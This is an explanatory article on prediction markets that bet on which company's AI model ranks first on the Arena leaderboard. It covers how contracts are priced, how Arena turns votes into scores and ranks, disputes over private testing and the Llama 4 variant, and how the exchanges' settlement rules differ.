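# Prediction markets on which company has the best AI model

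## What traders are betting on

Since 2024, people have been able to bet on which company's artificial intelligence (AI) model will rank first on a public leaderboard. They bet on prediction markets, exchanges where users trade claims about future events, and most of the bets run to the end of a month or a year. The leaderboard is nearly always Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, according to Contrary Research. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, the format LMSYS announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Arena uses the votes to give each model a score and a rank.

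One such bet was on which company would have the best AI model at the end of November 2026. On 24 November, Google's contract on the exchange Polymarket stood at 97.25 cents and Anthropic's at 1.45 cents, according to *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) from DeFi Rate, a tracker site that also advertises sign-up bonuses for the exchanges. Each contract would pay $1 if that company's model ranked first at the check on 30 November, and nothing otherwise. A hundred Google contracts therefore cost $97.25 and could earn $2.75 before fees, while a hundred Anthropic contracts cost $1.45 and could earn $98.55.

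The prices were lopsided because Google held the top three places on Arena's text leaderboard that day, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,539 points, Gemini 4 Argon at 1,528 and Gemini 4 Neon at 1,523. The contract covered any eligible Google model, so Google could lose only if another company's model passed all three within six days.

### Contracts, prices and probabilities

A claim of this kind, called an event contract, pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Its resolution is the official decision, made under the contract's rules, on whether the event happened. *TOPMODEL*, the terms for one type of AI contract on the rival exchange Kalshi, sets the payout at $1.00 and the smallest price step at one cent.

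Traders bet against each other, not against a bookmaker. For every person who pays 97 cents for a Yes, someone else has in effect paid 3 cents for the matching No. Either can leave early by selling to another trader. In Fortune's example, an election contract bought for 80 cents drops to 40 after a scandal, and the owner can sell at a loss or wait for the result.

The price works as a forecast because a trade's average profit depends on the event's probability. Suppose a contract costs *q* dollars and the event has probability *p*. The buyer gains 1 − *q* if the event happens and loses *q* if it does not, so the average profit is *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*. Buying at 97.25 cents makes sense only to someone who thinks Google's chance is above 97.25%, and selling only to someone who thinks it is lower. The probability inferred from a price in this way is called the implied probability.

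Prices are a less exact guide to probability when they approach 100%. In March 2026, a week before that month's market closed, Anthropic was priced at about 97%. PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026), an analysis by another tracker, attributes the missing 3% partly to the risk of a surprise release and partly to the poor return on a contract with only a few cents left to gain. A trader who is quite sure of the outcome may have better uses for the money.

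An outcome also has more than one price. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. The highest offer to buy is the bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the ask. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a market on a different AI question, one outcome cost 68.3 cents to buy as a Yes and 37.3 cents as a No. A Yes and a No together always pay $1, so buying the No at 37.3 cents amounts to selling the Yes at 62.7. The bid was 62.7 and the ask 68.3. Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 65.5%, but nobody could have traded at that price just then. Someone who bought a Yes and immediately sold it would have lost 5.6 cents.

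This matters when a market has several contracts, one for each company. In a month-end market only one company can win, so the chances must add up to 100%. The prices often do not. For the end of June 2026, PredictMarketCap listed the following on 24 March:

| Company | Listed price | Price divided by 116.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56.7% | 48.7% |
| OpenAI | 28.0% | 24.1% |
| Google | 26.5% | 22.8% |
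| xAI | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Total | 116.4% | 100% |

If all those prices had been available at once, traders could have locked in a profit. Buying No on each of the four companies would have cost $2.836 in total. At most one of the four could win, so at least three of the Nos would have paid out, returning at least $3. Traders usually take such opportunities quickly, which suggests that some of the listed prices were from old trades or were midpoints between a bid and ask that were far apart.

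The usual correction is to normalise the prices by dividing each one by their sum, which lowers Anthropic's from 57% to about 49%. This assumes that every price is too high by the same proportion, which may not be true. Anthropic's chance would be about 40% if its price contained the whole surplus over 100%, and 57% if it contained none.

Normalising can also overcorrect. For a weekly contract due on 23 May 2026, Robinhood's *Top AI this week* listed Claude, Anthropic's model, at 97 cents, ChatGPT and Gemini at 3 cents each, and two outsiders at 1 cent each. These prices add up to 105 cents, so normalising would lower Claude's implied probability to 92%. But the outsiders could not be priced below 1 cent, however unlikely they were to win, so part of the 5-cent excess had nothing to do with Claude.

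### Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold

Kalshi is the US-regulated exchange of the three. In November 2020 it announced that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, had approved it. Kalshi adds new kinds of contract by self-certification. According to InGame, this means the exchange notifies the CFTC of its plans and may go ahead if the regulator does not object, which is not the same as approval.

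The first entry about model rankings in the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) is dated 9 February 2024. It is a bet that an organisation's large language model (LLM, the kind of AI that produces text) would *not* rank first before a given date. A contract on whether an organisation would have the top-ranked LLM on a given date followed on 13 March. In PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025), a Kalshi spokesman said the exchange's AI-model markets began in 2023. Both dates can be right if the first of those markets was about something other than rankings.

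Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency, is larger than Kalshi for AI bets. In 2022 it paid $1.4 million to settle CFTC allegations that it ran an unregistered trading platform, and agreed to bar US users, according to Blockworks' *Kalshi launches election markets as CFTC turns to appellate court* (2024). It now directs Americans to a separate US site. Its AI markets go back at least to one on which model would be top on 31 December 2024. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, counts 505 traders and $243,000 of volume in that market. DeFi Rate puts volume at $36.3 million for the December 2025 market and $4.2 million for the October 2026 market. It puts Kalshi's October contracts at less than $100,000, though the two exchanges measure volume slightly differently.

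Manifold uses play money, which gives its users less reason to correct a bad price, but anyone can write a question there, and some of the questions have no equivalent on the other two platforms. Its users were betting on Arena by late 2024, in markets such as *Until what date will an OpenAI model hold the top position*.

### The types of question

In the basic form, traders bet on which company will rank first at a fixed hour on the last day of a month. In mid-October 2026, for instance, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported Polymarket odds of 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic and below 1% for OpenAI.

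Traders can also bet on the same question for 31 December, and the extra months change the prices a great deal. On 3 January 2025, Mousterou (2025) noted that Polymarket had Google's Gemini at 83% to lead at the end of that month. About four days later, according to a Manifold user, Polymarket had Google at only 36% to lead at the end of the year, with OpenAI at 33%.

Prices for the same date can also differ between exchanges. On 28 August 2025, PYMNTS found that Google's odds of having the best model at the end of 2025 were 58% on Kalshi and 66% on Polymarket. The rules may explain some of that gap, since Kalshi would have paid nobody in a tie.

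Kalshi's monthly contracts name a model instead of a company. A Yes on Claude Opus 5.5 loses if a different Claude model comes first, and Kalshi may not have listed the eventual winner. According to DeFi Rate, every model contract that Kalshi listed for July, September and October 2026 paid nothing, while Polymarket's company markets had a winner each time. Company contracts can also all lose. In Kalshi's year-end market on coding, which uses the test site LiveBench instead of Arena, all nine contracts become worthless if an unlisted company wins, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Normalising prices to 100% would be a mistake in such cases, because a sum of 90% may reflect a 10% chance that an unlisted competitor wins.

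Traders can also bet on which company will come second. Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of November?* reproduces the rules of a 2025 market that paid out on the company with the second-highest-scoring model. There have also been weekly contracts and a version of the month-end market that keeps style control on, which is Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

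Traders can also bet on whether a company will rank first at any time before a given date. Kalshi's *TOPAI* pays if an organisation holds first place alone at any one daily check in the period. A high price in such a market is therefore a forecast that the company will reach first place, even if only for a day. Several companies can do so in turn, so the prices can properly add up to far more than 100%. In Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, a 2026 market, Google stood at 77%, OpenAI at 41% and xAI at 21%, and the prices for all fourteen listed companies totalled 250%. Taken literally, this means traders expected an average of 2.5 of those companies to reach first place. That figure deserves little trust because only $14,247 had been traded, and Alibaba showed a 9% chance with no trading at all.

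### Short leads and lasting dominance

News about these markets mixes changes of leader with price reversals. The leader changes when a different company takes first place on Arena. A price reversal occurs on the exchange when, in a market that has not yet resolved, a different company becomes the favourite, the one with the highest implied probability. The favourite need not be the incumbent, the company in first place when traders make the forecast. If traders expect a rival's new model to win, they can move the price before Arena has ranked it, and the price may then barely change when the model takes first place.

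The favourite in the June 2026 market changed from Google to Anthropic. In December 2025, The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported that traders gave Google a 65% chance of leading at the end of June. By 24 March, Google had fallen to 26.5% and Anthropic led with the 57% shown in the table above. Google had ranked first at the end of January and Anthropic at the end of February, and traders revised their June forecast in response, although the contracts still had three months to run.

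Traders were also much less sure about June than about March. On that day in March, Anthropic stood at 97% for the end of the month, 57% for the end of June and 48% for the end of December (the December figure is from Kalshi). Normalised, the June and December figures are about 49% and 47%, so nearly all of the drop comes between the end of March and the end of June.

Some forecasts about AI concern lasting dominance, which here means that one developer stays so far ahead for so long that rivals can no longer catch up or constrain it. A month-end contract doesn't test for this, because it pays the same $1 however large the winner's lead is and however long it lasts. A few contracts come closer. One that Kalshi certified in November 2024 is on the gap in leaderboard points between OpenAI's best model and Google's, though only at a chosen date.

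The Manifold market on OpenAI's time in first place is the closest thing to a direct bet on how long a lead will last. Besides a series of dates, it offered the option "FOREVER", which stood at 19% in late 2024. That figure is hard to take seriously because the option for 1 October 2025 stood at 17%, and OpenAI could not stay first forever without also staying first until then. A bet on "FOREVER" could also never pay out, because no date would prove it right. An exchange could instead list a contract for 2040, but buyers would have to leave their money there until then.

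Nearly all the real bets close within about a year. Wagers that last weeks or months may be weak evidence about an advantage that would have to last for years.

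## How Arena's votes produce a first place

Traders who pay 97 cents for Google are betting on a score that Arena estimates from its visitors' votes. On 18 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard listed 422 models and counted 9,191,536 votes (Arena, 2026). It takes several steps to get from these votes to a company's first place, and Arena has changed most of those steps since 2024.

### From a prompt to a vote

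Each comparison, which Arena calls a battle, starts with a prompt that the visitor types. The visitor can vote for one of the two answers or call a tie, which according to Arena can mean that both are strong or both are weak. The models' names stay hidden until after the vote so that their reputations can't influence it. Visitors can also choose which two models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of the ranking because the models are not anonymous.

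Arena picks both models in the battles that count. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, all publicly available models usually have the same chance of appearing. At least one model in each battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. The remaining places can go to unreleased models, which appear under code names.

Since 12 May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats. It turns 10% of single-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena now estimates and corrects for both biases.

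Arena also throws some votes away. It limits how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops votes from conversations in which someone tried to learn a model's identity, for example by asking its name. Arena uses a language model to find these votes, which make up less than 4% of the total.

### From votes to a score

Arena could simply rank models by the share of battles they win, but a model that happened to meet weak opponents would then look too good. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, the researchers behind the original site, chose established statistical methods for ranking from pairwise comparisons. The one in use now is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor a score and turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If model A's score is *d* points above model B's, the probability that A wins a vote against B is

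P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A 100-point lead raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 64%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. When two models are close, each extra percentage point of wins corresponds to about 7 points of score.

Arena starts with votes rather than scores, so it has to apply the formula in reverse. For any set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each recorded vote, and a computer searches for the scores that make the whole record most probable. If there were only two models, and A won 527 votes to B's 473, the best-fitting gap would be 400 × log₁₀(527/473), or about 19 points. With hundreds of models, the scores have to fit all the pairings at once, and two models that have rarely met can still be compared through the opponents they share. Only the gaps between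 scores matter, since adding 1,000 points to every model would not change any prediction.

When the site opened in 2023, LMSYS used Elo, the chess rating system. Elo adjusts two models' ratings after every vote, so the result depends on the order of the votes. The Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

On 18 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood at 1,526 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,507. The gap of 19 points gives

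P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−19/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.896) = 0.527

Arena would therefore expect Carbon to win about 53% of votes between the two. Carbon's lead over Google's own Gemini 4 Argon, at 1,521, was worth only 50.7%. (The figure of 1,539 that DeFi Rate gave for Carbon six days later is 13 points higher. New votes could explain that, and so could a different setting of style control.)

Ties narrow the gaps between scores. Arena also publishes a leaderboard that excludes them, where Carbon leads Opus 5.5 by 24 points instead of 19. The 24-point lead implies that Carbon wins 53.4% of the votes that have a winner. About a quarter of each model's votes were ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each model, this percentage agrees with the one implied by the 19-point lead.

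Since July 2025, Arena has also given battles between frequently paired models less weight than battles between rarely paired ones. Otherwise, a model that had been on the site for a year would have far more influence on the fit than one added last week.

### How certain first place is

A score from a few thousand votes is an estimate, and different voters would have produced a slightly different one, so Arena prints a confidence interval beside each score. The example in the ranking code it published under its earlier name, LMArena, uses 95% intervals, which means that about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true score if the votes were a fair sample. Arena used to compute the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing votes, refitting the scores and measuring how much they vary. In July 2025 it replaced this with an equation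 that gives nearly the same intervals much faster.

These were the top four in mid-November 2026, on a board that Arena published shortly before it added Google's third model, Gemini 4 Neon:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,526 | 1,516–1,536 | 1–3 | 4,273 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,522 | 1,517–1,527 | 1–3 | 20,779 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,511 | 1,505–1,517 | 1–8 | 12,696 |
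| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1,507 | 1,501–1,513 | 3–10 | 15,793 |

Carbon's interval is twice as wide as Argon's because Carbon was newer and had about a fifth as many votes.

The rank spread is the range of places that a model could plausibly hold. Arena calculates a model's best possible rank as one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Opus 5.5's interval has an upper end of 1,513, and only the intervals of Carbon and Argon lie entirely above that, so its best rank is third. Arena calculates the worst possible rank as one more than the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of the model's own, which is tenth for Opus 5.5.

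Arena used to give each model its best possible rank as the official one, in a column labelled "Rank (UB)", for upper bound. Models could share a rank, because two models with overlapping intervals might both have no model clearly above them. In November 2024, The Decoder reported that Google's experimental Gemini Exp-1114 shared first place with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Arena ended shared ranks with a new ranking method, introduced on 14 November 2025 according to LMArena's blog. Every model now has its own rank, in order of score, and the uncertainty appears only in the rank spread.

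This was a large change for anyone betting on a company. Google led alone under the new rule in mid-November 2026, but under the old rule Carbon, Argon and Muse Wonder would all have ranked first, and Google would have shared the lead with Meta.

Arena still calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a loose definition. Carbon and Opus 5.5 could each have ranked third, so they count as tied, even though Carbon's interval is entirely above Opus 5.5's.

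The intervals also give a rough idea of how likely the leader is to be the better model. If the errors in the scores are independent and roughly bell-shaped, there was about a 75% chance that Carbon's true score was above Argon's, and a more than 99% chance that it was above Opus 5.5's. These figures account only for sampling error, not for voters who prefer a longer answer to a more accurate one, or for a developer that has tuned a model to please Arena's visitors.

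### Style control

A long answer with headings and bold text may win votes even if its content is no better. On 28 August 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced style control to separate the two. It adds four extra terms to the regression, the calculation that fits the scores. They measure how far the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. In the formula, the gap *d* becomes

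*d* + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + *c*₃*x*₃ + *c*₄*x*₄

where each *x* is the difference between the answers on one feature and each *c* is the number of points that the feature is worth to voters. The computer estimates the *c*'s from the votes at the same time as the models' scores. In effect, as Arena put it, length gets an Arena score of its own.

Suppose a model wins 56% of its votes against a rival, which gives it a lead of 42 points without style control. If its answers are usually longer, and the extra length is worth 30 points, its lead with style control is 12 points. Style control can separate the effect of length from quality because no model always writes the longer answer, so a model's win rate when its answer is longer can be compared with its win rate when it isn't.

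The adjustment changed the top of the leaderboard. On difficult prompts in August 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to share first place with OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. Three months later, style control moved Gemini Exp-1114 from shared first place to fourth.

Whether the adjusted score is fairer depends on why people like longer answers. If a longer answer wins because it explains more, style control removes some real quality along with the padding. The first version of style control also did not adjust for flattery or a friendly tone.

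Arena first offered style control as an option and later made it the default for ordinary chat. Judging by its changelog, it had done so by 26 August 2025, when it made an exception for its separate web search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. Visitors can still see the unadjusted scores, so a betting contract has to specify which version counts. In July 2026 Arena added the option of a leaderboard that takes into account both votes and the factual accuracy of answers.

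### Private testing

Developers can test models on Arena before releasing them. The policy LMSYS (2024) published in March 2024 let a developer enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label, privately receive its rating and samples of up to 20% of the votes, and withdraw the model at any time. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models by the site's second anniversary.

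*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that these tests had distorted the ranking. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best result will tend to publish a lucky one. If all 27 variants were equally good and each score had an interval of ±10 points, like Carbon's, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average, which is half of Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5.

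Arena replied that this bias "vanishes rapidly" as a model collects new votes after its release. Arithmetic supports this for the part of the bias that comes from luck. If a model starts with 4,000 votes from private testing and a score 10 points too high, and then collects 16,000 fair votes, the error shrinks to about 2 points even if the old votes still count. But month-end markets resolve on a fixed date, and if a model joins the leaderboard in the last days of a month, its position may still depend mainly on its private votes.

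New votes would also not fix the other half of the criticism, which concerns data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data from Arena's battles and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena showed the big companies' models to visitors more often and retired fewer of them. In an experiment, training a model on Arena data improved its results on Arena-style prompts by up to 112%. A developer with more of this data can learn what Arena's visitors like, and its model will keep winning their votes after release even if it is no better at anything else.

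Singh and colleagues thought ranking models by users' votes could provide a valuable signal if done well. Arena accepted several of their recommendations. It promised to mark retired models clearly, and it now keeps a public list of them. Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before its release, Arena has labelled its score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after the release.

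Arena still allows private testing. Its rules now openly let all developers test several variants, within the limits of Arena's system, and withdraw the ones they don't like. Although the rules are the same for everyone, they probably still favour large companies, which can afford to train more variants.

### The Llama 4 episode

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 had already drawn attention to the problem. A version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental had reached second place on Arena, but Meta released a different version to the public. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced Arena's statement and called it a "pseudo-apology". Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection, added the public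 version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its rules.

The public version did much worse. In November 2026 it was in 255th place with a score of about 1,327. Its rank was low partly because many better models had come out in the meantime, but it was also below other models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 92nd place.

Arena's rules now partly cover this case. A company may put a model on the leaderboard up to two weeks before its general release if it announces the plan publicly and makes the model available for ordinary chats on Arena. It must also confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can re-evaluate it. Under this rule, a company can take first place with a model that most people can't yet use elsewhere.

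Arena tightened its leaderboard conditions during 2026. The 30 April version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), required only that a model be available to the public. By October, the rules required availability to "the global public" and limited the leaderboard to first-party models, those that companies have built themselves.

### How few votes can matter

The ranking can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tests this on a published set of 57,477 Arena votes by fitting the Bradley-Terry model, looking for the votes whose removal would most change the order, and fitting the model again without them. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first. In another dataset, the same effect required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

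This is less alarming for betting markets than it sounds. The researchers picked the two most damaging votes out of 57,477, and losing two random votes would almost never matter. The models that changed places were both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, so a market on companies would have paid the same people either way. The two were also practically equal. In November 2026, both scored 1,313, with over 90,000 votes each.

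However, the test exposes a weakness in the confidence intervals. In some datasets, the intervals left a single model clearly in first place, yet removing a small fraction of the votes ended its sole lead. An interval shows how much a score would vary if the votes were a random sample, so it doesn't protect against a few votes that are there for a bad reason.

A person with a large bet on the outcome has a reason to rig the vote. The main obstacle is anonymity. Voters can't favour a model if they can't tell which answer it wrote, so Arena removes conversations that reveal a model's identity. In September 2025 it also began to remove the votes of people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. It said that such votes are arbitrary and do not reflect the quality of the answers, and did not mention betting.

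Arena has published its ranking code but releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can't recompute the live leaderboard or see which votes the filters have removed.

Arena's corrections can move the scores. When it began to count votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, it also phased in two months of older votes over the following month, and warned that scores might shift slightly. A slight shift is enough to change the leader if two companies are a point or two apart.

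### Scores without human votes

Arena normally lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and usually more. Collecting them can take days. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena introduced AutoEval on 30 July 2026, a faster method that can rank a new model in under an hour.

AutoEval replaces the voters with a reward model, an AI system that Arena has trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer people will prefer. Arena has the new model answer prompts from recent battles and pairs each answer with one that another model gave to the same prompt. The reward model gives each answer a number and converts the difference into the probability that people would prefer the new model's answer. If the probability is 55%, the new model gets 55% of a vote and its opponent gets 45%. Arena combines these fractional votes with the human votes for all the other models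 and fits the scores as usual. It marks the result "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the one from human votes, where 1 would be a perfect match. In head-to-head comparisons, AutoEval picked the right model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15.

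Most of the gaps at the top are smaller than that. On 18 November the first three models were within 8 points of one another, and 4 points separated Meta's best model from Anthropic's. Arena regards models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable, even when their scores come from human votes. If a new model with an AutoEval label enters just above the leader, the first few thousand people to vote on it could easily move it down to second place.

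## How a ranking becomes a payout

Under Polymarket's December 2026 rules, a model with the AutoEval label cannot win the market, even if Arena lists it first. A bet on the best AI model is in practice a bet on what Arena's leaderboard shows at a specific date and time, so a rule like this can determine which bets pay out.

### The December 2026 rules

Kalshi and Polymarket both use Arena's text leaderboard on 31 December, with style control removed. The table combines DeFi Rate's comparison of the monthly markets with Kalshi's published terms for its named-model contracts.

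| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract names | A model | A company |
| Time of the check (Eastern) | 10 a.m. | Noon |
| Main measure | Rank (UB) | Rank |
| Tie-breaks, in order | Score, number of votes, earlier release | Unrounded score, alphabetical order of companies |
| AutoEval models | No rule in the terms | Do not count |
| Arena is down at the check | Kalshi decides what to do | Wait for the site to return |

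A model that takes the lead at 11 a.m. can win on Polymarket but not on Kalshi. Kalshi also ignores revisions Arena makes after the contract expires, so the payout stands even if Arena later throws out suspicious votes. If a developer renames a model before the deadline, the contract applies to it under its new name.

Kalshi's main measure is Rank (UB), which Arena dropped as its official rank in November 2025. The nearest equivalent now is the top end of a model's rank spread, and several models can share first place on that measure. Kalshi breaks the tie by choosing the model with the highest score. The highest-scoring model always has a best possible rank of first, because no other model's whole confidence interval can lie above its own. Kalshi's winner can therefore differ from the top model in Arena's current ranking only if the top scores are equal.

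The later tie-breaks have nothing to do with quality. Counting votes and choosing the earlier release both favour a model that has been on the site longer. Alphabetical order favours Anthropic over Google and Google over OpenAI. Traders can at least see these rules before they buy, and unrounded scores will almost never tie.

Neither exchange requires the winning model to be available to the public. Kalshi's terms require only that it be on the leaderboard. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, a tracker page that reproduces the rules of Polymarket's year-end market, lists no access requirement either. Polymarket does require public access for a bet on the score of xAI's next model, according to the rules reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Next xAI Model*.

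Arena can list a model in the two weeks before its general release, when only selected users have access to it. A model listed this way counts, so a company could use the exception to win a month-end market.

If Arena is down at noon, Polymarket keeps the market open and uses the first check after the site returns. A rival's model could join the leaderboard during the outage and change which company wins. If the site never comes back, the monthly market resolves to "Other", and every contract on a named company loses. The year-end market would use another source. Both markets have the same deadline, so a Google contract would lose in the monthly market but could still win in the year-end one.

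Kalshi has more discretion. Under its January 2025 rulebook, Kalshi can choose a new source or move the deadline if the original source is unavailable. If it still can't determine the result, it can settle each contract at its last traded price. A contract that last traded at 60 cents would then pay Yes holders 60 cents and No holders 40 cents. If Kalshi considers that price unfair, its Outcome Review Committee decides how to divide the money.

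### One leaderboard and two payouts

An invented leaderboard shows how far the results can diverge. Suppose that at 10 a.m. on 31 December, Arena's top two models are tied:

| Model | Company | Rank | Score shown | Unrounded score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lark | Alder | 1 | 1,530 | 1,529.8 | 9,000 |
| Heron | Birch | 1 | 1,530 | 1,530.3 | 6,000 |

The models have the same rank and score, so Kalshi compares their votes. Lark has more votes, so its contract pays $1. This assumes Kalshi uses the rounded scores shown, since its terms don't mention unrounded ones. If Polymarket checked the same table, it would use the unrounded scores, and Heron's company, Birch, would win.

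But Polymarket does not check the ranking until noon. At 11 a.m. Arena adds Wren, a model from a third company called Cedar, with a score of 1,534. Wren is now alone in first place, so Polymarket pays people who bet on Cedar. Kalshi's payout on Lark doesn't change. If Wren's score had an AutoEval label, Polymarket would skip it and pay people who bet on Birch.

These differences can make a trader lose money when trying to exploit a gap in prices. Suppose a No on Lark costs 45 cents on Kalshi and a Yes on Alder costs 50 cents on Polymarket. A trader might buy both for 95 cents and expect a certain profit of 5 cents, because one of them should pay $1 whether or not Lark comes first. In this example neither pays, because Lark won on Kalshi and Cedar won on Polymarket, so the trader loses the full 95 cents. DeFi Rate warns traders about this risk.

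### How the rules changed

Kalshi's first ranking contracts paid nobody if two companies tied, because a company needed a top-ranked model that was not tied with another one. Arena let models share a rank at the time, and by March 2024 two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 were tied with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus for first place.

Kalshi responded on 14 March with a clarification, which Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* reproduces. Kalshi said that the contract used the rank, not the score behind it, and that a company would still win if its only tie was between two of its own models. However, if GPT-4 and Claude 3 tied on the final date, the contracts on OpenAI and Anthropic would both resolve to No.

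That rule made prices harder to interpret. A company's price was the chance that it would lead alone, so the prices of all the companies should have added up to less than 100%, with the shortfall including the chance of a tie. Ties could be common under the old ranking method. For example, it would have tied Google and Meta for first in mid-November 2026, and every Yes bet would have lost.

Splitting the payout avoids this problem. The Manifold question's creator chose to resolve a tie at 50% for each company. In its coding contract based on LiveBench, Kalshi similarly splits the $1 equally among the companies tied for first. The prices can then add up to 100% even if there is a tie, as long as the exchange has listed every possible winner.

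Kalshi instead chose tie-breaks for its Arena contracts, probably through an amendment that took effect in April 2025. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* notes that the amendment did not apply to the 2025 year-end contract, in which a tie would still resolve every company to No. Leaving that contract unchanged was fair to people who had already bought it under the old rule. The old rule hardly mattered in the end, because Arena stopped giving models shared ranks about six weeks before the contract resolved.

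In January 2025, Mousterou described how Polymarket used alphabetical order to break ties. By that autumn, Polymarket settled its contracts by score, as the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* show. This resolved most shared ranks, because two models in joint first place usually had different scores.

It did not deal with rounding. The leaderboard shows scores as whole numbers, so two models less than a point apart can appear tied. If the gap is *g* points, where *g* is less than 1, the chance that both scores round to the same number is about 1 − *g*. A company with a lead of 0.4 points therefore had about a 60% chance of appearing tied with its rival. If the rival came first in the alphabet, it could win the market with the lower score.

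Polymarket's later rules fix this by comparing the unrounded scores before the names. They also use rank instead of the score as the main measure. Polymarket made this change during 2026. The contract in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* still used the score, while the tie-breaks in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* match those of the newer rank-based rules. By then Arena was ranking models in order of score, so the switch would rarely have changed the winner. Its main advantage is probably that Arena, not Polymarket, orders the models.

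The AutoEval exclusion solves a newer problem, which is that a company could win at noon on predicted votes and lose its lead a day later when human votes came in.

### Companies and named models

A Google contract on Polymarket covers even the models that Google releases after the trader has bought it. Kalshi's monthly contracts on named models give no such protection. DeFi Rate's figures show how much people had traded in the three months when every model listed on Kalshi lost:

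| Month in 2026 | Models listed on Kalshi | Kalshi volume | Winner on Polymarket | Polymarket volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | All lost | $1,688,552 | Anthropic | $8,226,985 |
| September | All lost | $254,230 | Anthropic | $4,241,419 |
| October | All lost | $96,867 | Google | $4,242,635 |

In each of those months the winner was almost certainly a model that Kalshi had not listed. The only other explanation is that the leader changed in the two hours between the checks. Everyone who held a Yes contract on Kalshi lost, including people who had correctly predicted the company.

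Kalshi counts even two versions of the same model separately. In February 2026 it paid out on Claude Opus 4.6, and from March to June it paid out on the "thinking" version, which reasons at greater length before it answers. A trader who stayed with the February winner would have lost in March, although Anthropic was still in first place. Polymarket paid Anthropic's backers in all five months.

The relation between the two kinds of contract is simple if they have the same deadline and tie-breaks:

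P(company wins) = sum of P(each listed model wins) + P(an unlisted model from that company wins)

Adding the prices of the listed Claude models therefore gives only a minimum for Anthropic's chance. The last term can be small in a quiet month, but it grows when a company is about to release something new, and in July it turned out to be the only term that mattered.

What a contract pays on can also vary within an exchange. Kalshi's year-end contract for 2026 pays on a company, according to the rules in Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, while its weekly contracts are on brands such as Claude and Gemini, as Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026) shows. If Anthropic took first place with a new model on 30 December, people with a year-end Claude contract would win, while people with monthly Claude contracts might all lose. Polymarket has also offered some markets on named models. In the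 one that Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) describes, alphabetical order would put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of its thinking version in an exact tie.

Contracts on second place are also easy to misread as bets on the second-best company. They pay out on the company that owns the second-best *model*, which may also own the best one. At the end of December 2025, Google won both the first-place market and the second-place market, according to Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December?* Traders had put about $2 million through the second-place market, including $296,000 on the xAI contract and $262,000 on the Anthropic one.

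Google was in an even stronger position on 24 November 2026, when it had the top three models. If Polymarket had checked first, second and third place that day, Google could have won all three.

### Settling disputes

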